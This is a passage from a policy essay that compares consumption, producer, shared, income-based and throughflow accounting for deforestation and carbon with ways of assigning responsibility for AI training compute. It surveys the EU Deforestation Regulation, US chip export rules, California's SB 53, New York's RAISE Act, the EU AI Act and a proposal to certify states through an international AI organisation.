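Critics say consumption accounts excuse producers. If Brazil's account leaves out all clearing for exported soy, its figure stays the same whether or not the government polices that clearing. In *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade*, Kander, Jiborn and colleagues (2015) make the same complaint about consumption accounts of carbon, which give a country no credit for cleaning up its export industries.

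Defenders reply that importers can put pressure on exporters, for instance by taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Territorial accounts also excuse people. Harris and Symons (2013) argue that these accounts deflect attention from consumption and contribute to deadlock in climate negotiations. A Brazilian farmer still has duties under Brazilian law when the deforested hectares are attributed to Germany.

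These replies defend using consumption accounts alongside other accounts, but not as the only basis for responsibility. If a regulator attributed compute only to the buyer, neither the cloud company nor the host state would gain anything by checking who was using the chips.

Kander and colleagues propose to repair the consumption account by changing what it subtracts:

technology-adjusted footprint = territorial emissions + emissions from making imports − what average exporters would have emitted making the same exports

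Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide making steel for export, and average exporters would have emitted 200 making the same steel. An ordinary consumption account adds the 100 tonnes as domestic emissions and subtracts them as exports, leaving zero. The adjusted account subtracts 200 instead, which leaves the country with a credit of 100. Under the adjusted account, a country that emitted 300 tonnes making the same steel would still be responsible for 100.

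The adjustment lowers the EU's consumption footprint from above its territorial emissions to below them. The unadjusted footprint suggests that the EU moved pollution abroad. The method assumes that if a country stopped exporting, average producers would replace its goods. Kander and colleagues accept that this assumption works better for small changes in trade than for large ones.

### Splitting one total

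Producer responsibility assigns harm to whoever runs the harmful process, or to the country where it runs. Extended producer responsibility also holds manufacturers responsible for what happens to their products later. Lenzen and colleagues report that the main push for the extended version came from northern European countries that were running out of landfill in the late 1980s and early 1990s. For a training run, the cloud company or the host state would be responsible under the ordinary version, and the developer under the extended one.

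Gallego and Lenzen, in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, worked out how to divide a harm among everyone in a supply chain without counting any of it twice. Each firm adds the harm it causes directly to the harm passed on by its supplier, keeps a share and passes the rest to its customer. They left open how large the share should be. Lenzen and colleagues proposed

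share a firm keeps = v ÷ (x − T)

where v is the value it adds (its sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs), x is its total output, and T is what branches of the same industry sell to each other.

Their example is a jar of food whose production takes up 8.8 ha of land, nearly all of it at the sand mine. The table compares four ways of assigning that land.

| Party | Land it uses directly (ha) | Everyone counts the whole chain behind them (ha) | Each firm keeps half (ha) | Each firm keeps its value-added share (ha) |
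|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Jar maker | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food company | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Total | 8.8 | 42.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If each firm keeps half of the responsibility that reaches it and passes on the rest, the shares add up to the right total, but firms can manipulate them. For example, when the food company sells through a separate agent that adds no value, the agent takes half of the consumer's share, which falls from 0.7 to 0.35 ha even though the food is the same. Under the value-added rule, the agent takes nothing and the other shares don't change.

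Lenzen and colleagues also defend value added as a rough measure of control, because a firm that adds a lot of value has usually transformed its inputs. Some of the organisations they consulted objected that a firm could do great damage while adding little value, and would then keep little of the responsibility. They accept this consequence because they think most of the responsibility in such a case lies with the industries further down the chain that created the demand. Temurshoev and Miller, in *Distance-based shared responsibility*, suggest basing the shares on an industry's average distance along the supply chain instead of on value added.

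Suppose the cloud company keeps 50% of the responsibility for the earlier invented run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer keeps 60% of what remains, and users take the rest.

| Party | Calculation | Share | Compute assigned (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 50% of the run | 50% | 10²⁶ |
| Developer | 60% of the remaining 50% | 30% | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Users | The rest | 20% | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The cloud company gets the largest share because the computing happens on its chips and it takes its share first, although the developer chose the data and the size of the run. The real formula might give the cloud company even more. Chips count as capital, not as inputs the company uses up, so a cloud company that collects $100 million in rent and spends $30 million on electricity and other supplies adds $70 million of value and keeps 70% of the responsibility. The formula doesn't work for a developer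 that publishes its weights for free, because there are no sales to divide by.

The host state has no share, because it neither buys nor sells chip time. Value added is a poor measure of control over training, though it may be a fair one in a food factory.

### Following income and intermediaries

Responsibility can also be assigned by income. Marques, Rodrigues and colleagues (2012), in *Income-based environmental responsibility*, assign emissions to those who earn wages, profits and rents from supplying whatever made the emissions possible. Earlier researchers had called this downstream responsibility. If a country sells oil and its customers burn it, the seller's account includes the resulting emissions.

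Income-based accounting assigns Norway 143 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2004, compared with 52 million emitted on its territory and 47 million from its consumption. It assigns the United States 4,650 million tonnes, less than the 5,512 million from its consumption. For a training run, it would assign part of the compute to the employees and shareholders of Nvidia and TSMC. Chip companies profit from training, but they usually have less say than the developer over what it produces. As with the other benefit-based arguments, their profit is a better reason to make them contribute to a fund than to make them answer for a particular model.

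All these methods divide a fixed total. Beaufils, Berthet and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond production and consumption*, give up the fixed total to count everything that passes through a country. They remove the country from a model of world trade and add up the emissions from every supply chain that started there, ended there or passed through it.

Germany's total for 2015 was about 1,260 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than twice its territorial or consumption-based figure. (None of the three includes direct emissions by final users, such as those from private cars.) The total includes 380 million tonnes emitted abroad to supply consumers abroad, such as emissions from making foreign aluminium for cars that Germany builds and exports. Beaufils and colleagues present the total as the emissions that Germany could potentially influence. Removing Germany would not prevent all of them,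 because other countries would build cars instead.

Berthet, Fusacchia and colleagues applied the method to forests in *A trade-based Forest Club as a path to halting Tropical deforestation*. They found that goods linked to about 12,000 ha of deforestation a year, or 0.6% of tropical deforestation for agriculture, passed through the EU on their way to consumers elsewhere. If soy goes from Brazil to China through the EU and Turkey, the clearing behind it counts in full for both the EU and Turkey, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

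A throughflow account of the invented run would list the full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the developer's country, the cloud company's country and the host state. Because it counts the same compute three times, it would be useless for deciding how much to charge each country, but it is a reasonable list of countries that may have had a chance to intervene.

### Whether duties should add up to 100%

The next table applies the four grounds to a training run.

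| Party | Causing the run | Benefiting | Preventing harm | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Orders it and decides its size | Owns the model and can sell its services | Can test the model, stop the run or decide not to release it | Usually can, though it may depend on investors |
| Cloud company | Supplies chips, which a competitor might have supplied instead | Collects rent | Can refuse or cut off a customer, but may not know what the job is | Usually can |
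| Host state | Allows the data centre to operate | Gains tax and some jobs | Can inspect the site and order a shutdown | Varies widely |
| Final user | Adds to demand, mostly after training has ended | Uses the model | Has almost no control over training, but controls its own use | Mostly cannot pay for a large harm |

In the first three columns, the case for assigning responsibility is strongest for the developer. This supports a weaker version of the fifth premise, that the buyer is a right party to answer for the risk. The premise as stated makes the buyer the only right party, and the third column counts against that, because the cloud company and the host state can each do something useful that the developer might prefer they didn't.

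When several parties share a cost, their shares have to add up to 100%. If a disaster costs €10 million, collecting €14 million from them overcharges someone. A duty to prevent the disaster is different, because one party can fulfill it without reducing what another has to do.

Suppose a developer's safety review misses one dangerous run in ten, and a cloud company's review misses one in five. If the two divide the runs equally, they miss 15% of the dangerous ones. If both review every run and their mistakes are independent, they miss only 2%. The gain disappears if the cloud company just reads the developer's report and agrees with it.

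A party's duties also don't shrink with its share of the compute. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that a company should take on a developer's obligations if its fine-tuning removes a model's safety layers, but not if it fine-tunes in standard ways that don't change the risks much. In the earlier example, fine-tuning took half a percent of the compute used to train the original model. If a company used that compute to remove the safeguards, it should still have a full duty to deal with the result.

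The main argument against overlapping duties is that each party may leave the work to the others. Lenzen and colleagues quote a criticism of product stewardship, under which everyone who designs, sells or uses a product is responsible for reducing its environmental impact. The critics found that it made no single party clearly responsible, which weakened the push to prevent waste.

Specific duties would reduce that danger, which is real and would remain if everyone were simply told to be careful. The developer could be required to test the model, the cloud company to know its customer and be able to cut off the job, and the host state to inspect the site. Each would be fully responsible for its own duty, whatever the others did. Final users would have duties about how they use the model but none about its training, which they cannot influence.

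Percentages become useful again when someone has to pay for a harm. Many legal systems allow a victim to recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who then settle their shares among themselves. Those shares would probably depend on what each one failed to do, which value added does not measure.

### Credit for choosing a better site

A developer can often choose where to train, so perhaps it should get credit for choosing a host state with stricter rules. Dietzenbacher, Cazcarro and Arto (2020) make a similar proposal for carbon in *Towards a more effective climate policy on international trade*. They show that even the technology-adjusted account can penalise a country for trade that lowers global emissions. Under their scheme, a country gets a credit if its choice of goods and trading partners saves more emissions than the average country's trade, and a penalty if it saves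 less.

Most of the credits and penalties for 2009 were small. Dietzenbacher and colleagues attribute this to firms choosing trading partners for profit, without considering emissions. The largest penalty for any pair of countries was 61 million tonnes, for trade between the United States and China.

A credit for lower carbon emissions from training would be easy to calculate from the tonnes emitted at each site. A credit for lower risk would require estimating how much danger a well-regulated site removes. Such a site can help prevent theft of the model's weights, but not misuse after release.

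A developer's choice of data centre may not reduce the total risk of theft. If the most secure data centres are full, a developer that gets a place in one pushes another customer into a less secure one, much as an exporter can send its deforestation-free soy to Europe and the rest to China. The developer would deserve more credit if its demand led someone to build another secure site.

Letting credits offset compute is also risky. Kander and colleagues say that a country should not be able to lower its own footprint in ways that raise global emissions. A developer could similarly use the credit from a well-guarded site to offset a larger and more dangerous run. It would be safer to treat the choice of site as evidence that the developer has met its duty to protect the weights, and to leave its duty to test the model unchanged.

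## Laws and proposals that follow the place, the buyer or the market

The European Union's law on imported deforestation makes companies responsible for particular goods and does not use national totals. Lawmakers writing rules for AI have mostly taken a similar approach, attaching duties to the place where training happens, the company that commissions it, or the market where the model is sold.

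### Conditions on goods entering the EU

The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, and listed products made from them, such as chocolate and tyres. A company can sell these goods in the EU only if nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020 to produce them, they were produced legally in the country of origin, and a due diligence statement covers them. The same conditions apply to goods from EU farms and, as HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026* (2026) notes, to exports from the EU.

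The company has to prove this for every plot of land where the crop grew. It must collect each plot's coordinates, with a full outline for plots larger than four hectares, so that inspectors can compare them with satellite images. If a shipload of soy contains beans from 500 farms, all 500 have to pass. The company can't mix in beans of unknown origin and assume that most are clean, whereas a trade account divides a country's deforestation evenly among its exports.

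After several delays, the EU's deforestation rules are due to take effect on 30 December 2026, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026). That date applies to large and medium-sized companies, while smaller ones have until 30 June 2027. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026) describes how soy traders in Brazil, cocoa companies in Ghana and palm oil farmers in South-East Asia are adapting to the new traceability requirements, and where they fall short.

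The regulation can allow soy to which a trade account assigns deforestation, and can bar soy to which the account assigns none. In the invented country whose farmers clear forest only in the north, an importer that buys entirely from the south can sell all its soy in the EU, although the national average assigns deforestation to that soy. The two can also differ because of when a plot was cleared. After about 2026, an account with five-year amortisation assigns no deforestation to soy from a plot cleared in 2021, but the EU will still refuse soy from that plot in 2040. The regulation allows soy from a plot cleared in 2019 from the start, although the account would assign deforestation to its harvests until about 2024.

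The regulation also does not charge any government or company for the total deforestation embodied in EU imports, even if that total rises, as long as each cargo meets the conditions.

Officials used trade accounts to help choose the commodities the regulation targets. According to its preamble, they started with eight and compared the hectares of deforestation linked to EU consumption of each one with the value of its imports. Oil palm and soy each accounted for about a third of the hectares, wood for 9%, cocoa for 8%, coffee for 7%, cattle for 5% and rubber for 3%. Maize, the eighth, was left out. Zantow (2026) argues in *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* that the policy could reduce forest loss because it targets the commodities and countries most closely linked to the EU's footprint. Inspectors do not need the footprint, however, to check an individual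 shipment.

One part of the regulation does depend on the country of production. The European Commission rates each producing country as low, standard or high risk, and national authorities must check at least 1%, 3% or 9% of the companies that buy from it. The first list, in May 2025, rated only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high risk, and rated Brazil and Indonesia as standard risk. A higher risk rating makes a check more likely but does not bar the goods.

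The regulation still leaves out a good deal. Much of the Cerrado has too few trees to count as forest under the regulation, so farmers can clear it and sell the soy they grow there in Europe. Brazilian chicken fed on soy from newly cleared land can also enter, because the regulation does not cover chicken.

### Rules tied to where training happens

Copyright is the clearest example of a law that depends on the place of training. Each country's copyright law covers copying within that country, and training normally involves copying the data onto the developer's servers. Japan and Singapore allow much of this copying without permission. A developer can therefore face different rules for the same books and photographs depending on where its servers are.

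The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The copyright claim depended on where the training took place, whereas a buyer account would have attributed the run to Britain because Stability AI, which bought the compute, was British.

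Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing article that Stability AI had in effect imported into Britain. This argument is close to embodied deforestation, since it treats something that happened during production as part of the product. The High Court rejected it in November 2025 because the model did not store copies of the photographs, and later gave Getty permission to appeal. A week after the High Court's judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, finding that a model that had memorised the lyrics contained copies of them. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, training abroad will give developers less protection, because any copies in a model are imported with it.

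Host states can also refuse a data centre planning permission, limit its water use, and decide who pays for new power lines. Most of these powers concern local burdens. In the United States, for example, the House passed a bill meant to shield Americans from energy costs attributed to data centres, and Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Such a bill would apply in the same way whether the chips were training a virus model or translating text.

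### American export controls and the buyer's headquarters

The United States has gone furthest in regulating by buyer. Since November 2023, American companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the recipient is in another country (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The Commerce Department restated this rule in guidance on 31 May 2026, and told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

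That rule covered a Chinese company buying chips in Malaysia, but the position was less clear when the company rented them from a Malaysian owner. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with rentals by attaching the licence to the chips going into the data centre. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide companies of Chinese parentage with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, as Morrison Foerster describes it. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is

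1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. The rule covers rentals far too small for training a frontier model, since chips just under the limit, running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, would need more than ten years to finish the invented run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit, if they perform like B200s.

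Several details make it harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large job between two linked sites.
- The licence requirement also applies when an owner changes the use of chips that it imported for other customers.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them, however small their share of its value.
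- Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may face export restrictions.

The same rule also regulates by place. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might divert them, but it exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents. One data centre in Johor could therefore need a licence for chips that a neighbouring one could import without it. American officials seem to regard place as a useful warning sign when they cannot be sure of the buyer.

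A rule that identifies buyers can be strict or lenient towards them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences covering certain chips bound for China. The Commerce Department granted licences for Nvidia's older H200 in May, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

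The controls are meant to limit what China can do, so a Chinese developer with excellent safety tests needs the same licence as a careless one. They don't make the buyer answerable for a model's risks, as the fifth premise of the analogy would. They show that a government can attach a rule to the buyer of rented compute without knowing how many FLOP the buyer used. Instead, they depend on tracing who owns the buyer, which can change, as it did with Manus.

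The November rule probably does not reach chips that never leave the United States, since it applies to exports and to transfers abroad. Restricting a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio would require a different law. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. In September, according to Roll Call, Senate Democrats were pressing for two export bills on other matters. One would require advanced chips to carry a way of tracking their location, and the other would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Republicans had agreed to put both into the annual defence bill, which was stalled until after the November elections.

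A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, objecting to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reports would help when a cloud company notices misuse and wants to disclose it, but they would not provide a register of who trains which models.

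The November rule also does not cover model weights, the product of training. It repealed a control category for them that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. A company outside China can therefore train a model on unrestricted chips and sell the weights to a Chinese customer without a licence under that category.

### State laws on large developers

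California and New York regulate developers for a different reason, to make them manage the dangers of their own models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments when they release a model. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

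The developer's duties do not depend on who owns the chips or where they are. If a Californian developer moved a training run from Oregon to Malaysia halfway through, it would still have to count the whole run.

SB 53 also appears to count earlier training by someone else, because its compute total includes the original run as well as any later changes the developer makes to an existing model. A published model's training would then count again for every company that fine-tuned it. This double counting would distort a national account, but California can count the same run for every company because it only has to decide whether each one exceeds the threshold, not add their totals together. This leaves open whether a company that made trivial changes should be treated as a frontier developer, though the revenue test partly addresses the problem by sparing smaller firms the heaviest duties.

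New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it can cover a developer based elsewhere that offers its model there. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which a compute threshold alone could miss.

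Under both laws, most of the evidence comes from the developer, and a state that doubts a figure cannot easily check it against a data centre in another country.

### The European Union's rules on AI models

The EU AI Act is the AI law most like the Deforestation Regulation, because it sets conditions for entering a market and applies wherever the model was made. It covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative inside it.

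The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

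Suppose country D, where half of the invented model's use takes place, belongs to the EU. A final-user account assigns D half of the training run, or 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act counts all 2 × 10²⁶, and would still do so if D had only 1% of the users. Any number of markets can each count the whole run this way, and it doesn't matter if their figures add up to more than the computing that took place.

The developer's documentation must also include the compute used for training, which is the first item on the list of records a buyer account would need. But developers keep this information for the regulator, and most of it is not public. The Act does not require officials to total the figures by country.

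The Act also requires developers who sell models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have reserved their works from data mining. A recital in the preamble says this should apply wherever the copying for training took place. Copyright is territorial, so it is open to dispute whether a recital can extend it that far. But the EU can at least make a copyright policy a condition of sale, just as it can refuse soy from a plot in Brazil without having authority over the farmer.

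Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that stripped out the safeguards using half a percent of that compute would not count as a provider under this rule, but it would under the test that Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer propose.

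Developers can avoid the Act by keeping their models off the EU market, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. The guidelines partly close this gap. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the provider's duties. The larger gap is products made with AI outside the EU. A foreign manufacturer can use an unregulated model to design a pump and sell the pump in Germany without placing any model on the EU market.

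The soy rule may do little more than divert trade, but the AI Act is harder to avoid by sending different products to different markets. A developer that wanted one model for Europe and a less carefully trained one for everyone else might have to pay for two training runs, so it would often be cheaper to train one model that meets the European rules and sell it everywhere. This applies only to duties that affect training, because a developer can easily switch off an answer filter for customers outside Europe.

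### A proposal to certify states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that states bar imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from jurisdictions that an international body has not certified. This is the closest existing proposal to the deforestation model, because whether a product can be imported depends on the conditions in which something in its supply chain was made. However, the certification would apply to states and would not account for how much compute each one bought.

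The body would be a new International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled on organisations for civil aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. It would work in four steps.

1. The IAIO agrees minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. As one possible version, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.
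3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks whether the laws exist and whether the regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and can also refuse to sell them chips.

The IAIO would audit states rather than companies, to keep commercial secrets within each country. An international inspector who examined the leading developers would learn how they train their models, and rival governments might use the inspectorate to get that information. American officials would therefore inspect American companies, and the IAIO would inspect the officials' work. A small country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies directly.

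Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines but cannot punish anyone. The United States can then ban airlines from a country whose oversight falls short, which most governments want to avoid because access to American airports is valuable. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this decline. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with international anti-money-laundering standards in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but note that it is hard to know how much money laundering this prevented.

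International agreements often fail because punishing a violator is a burden that each state would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues propose making the import ban a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would need to cooperate to avoid it. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on the largest markets staying in. If one of them left, other states might decide that losing access to that market was worse than losing their certificates, and the scheme could collapse quickly.

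#### Which state needs the certificate

The proposal describes the import rule in two ways, and the difference matters when the developer and the chips are in different countries. One version would require any AI used in developing a product to have been *trained* in a certified jurisdiction. The other would admit a product only if every jurisdiction involved in its supply chain is certified.

In the invented run, the developer is in A, the chips are in B and their owner is in C. Under the first version only B needs a certificate, so it is a host-state rule. A developer from an uncertified country could comply by renting chips in a certified one, which may be a good result, because the data centre would then have to check the developer's licence. Under the second version A, B and C would probably all need certificates. That is harder to avoid, but it would also bar a careful developer in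 A if C had no certificate.

Neither version depends on any country's total. A certified state could keep its certificate while hosting a thousand large training runs, but an uncertified state could not export the result of even one.

#### Whether trade law would allow it

Trager and colleagues think such a ban could be legal under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, if those rules apply to AI, which is debatable. The main agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industries. The agreements also make exceptions for essential security interests.

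A WTO panel would probably ask whether the ban was necessary. It would consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the goal's importance. They think the other three factors depend on the ban's design, and that agreed international standards would help.

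The harder legal question is whether a country can ban a product for how it was made when the product is no different. A pump designed with an uncertified model may be identical to one designed without it. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover production methods.

A WTO dispute over shrimp gives some guidance. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that saving turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept different but comparably effective foreign programmes, and to let in turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries. The Appellate Body upheld the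 revised ban in 2001.

A ban on all AI from uncertified states resembles the version that lost. It could be easier to defend if it let a developer in an uncertified state prove that its own model met the standards, perhaps through the IAIO's optional inspections of companies. The proposal would then be closer to the Deforestation Regulation, which applies its test to the plot of land and uses the country only to set how often checks are made. A losing country could also delay the outcome for a long time by appealing, because the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since 2019.

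#### Finding the AI in a product

The import ban would be hardest to enforce at the border. An inspector who doubts the origin of some soy can check satellite images of the plot and sometimes test the beans, but nothing in a pump shows which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products, and mention chain-of-custody audits, which follow certified wood from the forest through each company that handles it. They also note ways to mark digital files and detect tampering. A mark can identify a model file or an image, but it doesn't help much once an engineer has read a model's advice and drawn the pump herself.

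An importer would therefore have to rely on what its suppliers declare. Suppose a car contains parts and software from 40 suppliers, each of which has a 99% chance of correctly reporting the AI it used. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole declaration is right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

Some of those suppliers will not know the answer. They may use design software whose maker rents a model from another company, which distilled it from a third company's model. If that third model came from an uncertified state, it is unclear whether the car embodies it. Published weights raise the same question, since a supplier in a certified state can download them without buying anything from abroad.

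Online services do not pass through customs. A user in D might open a travel website run from country H. The website might send easy questions to one developer's model and hard ones to another's, then replace both models a week later. Regulators could require the website to keep records and could order app stores or payment companies to stop serving it. They could sometimes recognise a model from its answers, though fine-tuning would make this harder. Regulators could take these steps for a few hundred large services, but not for every website.

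The rule would also need a minimum level of AI use. If one question to a chatbot counts, almost every manufactured product will soon embody AI, and the import ban will apply to most of world trade. The Deforestation Regulation avoids this by listing products in which the commodity is a substantial ingredient. A workable AI version might cover models sold as such, online services built mainly on them, and machines that run a model when in use, such as self-driving cars. The rule would then miss the pump again, which matters if the aim is to put pressure on every uncertified state, but much less if it is to keep dangerous models off the market.

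### What each rule needs to know

The rules differ a good deal in the evidence they need, and so in what can get past them.

| Rule | What it counts | Who must act | Evidence needed | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Deforestation Regulation | Plots cleared after 2020 | The company that first sells the goods in the EU | Coordinates, dates and proof of legality | Cleared savanna, soy-fed chicken, goods sold elsewhere |
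| Copyright law on training | Copies made in the country | Whoever makes the copies | The data used and the location of the servers | Training abroad, unless the model itself contains copies |
| Host-state powers | Buildings, power and water | The data-centre operator | Permits and meter readings | What the chips are doing |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Computing capacity supplied to companies of Chinese parentage | Chip exporters and data centres | Customers' headquarters and ultimate parents | Small rentals, Chinese-made chips, finished models |
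| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FLOP per model, and the developer's size | The developer | The developer's own records | Models below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | FLOP per model offered in the EU | The developer, or whoever brings the model to the EU | Technical documentation and test results | Models kept off the EU market, and goods designed with them |
| Trager and colleagues' proposal | Whether states are certified | States and importers | Audits of states, and a record of the AI behind each product | AI that nobody declares |

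None of these measures needs a national compute footprint. A regulator applying SB 53 or the AI Act needs to know the size of one training run, but not how many other runs the same country bought. An American exporter needs to know who owns the data centre's customers. The November rule is the closest the law comes to a buyer account, because it adds up compute by the buyer's nationality. But it does so only within one data centre or a linked group, and it measures capacity rather than the training done.

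The IAIO might come closer, since Trager and colleagues suggest it could track where advanced chips are and who owns them. That would help it notice a state with far more chips than its licensed data centres report. But the result would be an inventory of hardware by host and owner, and a country would not fail the audit for having a large one.

A footprint could still be useful before a law exists, as it was for the Deforestation Regulation. Officials deciding whether to regulate data centres or developers would want to know how much of their country's compute is abroad, and a rough estimate would be enough. A second estimate a few years later could show whether training had moved to places the law did not reach.

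By contrast, a treaty that capped each country's training compute would need national totals precise enough to enforce the cap. Its negotiators would first have to agree whether a training run counts against the buyer's country, the country where the chips are located, or the home country of the company that owns them.
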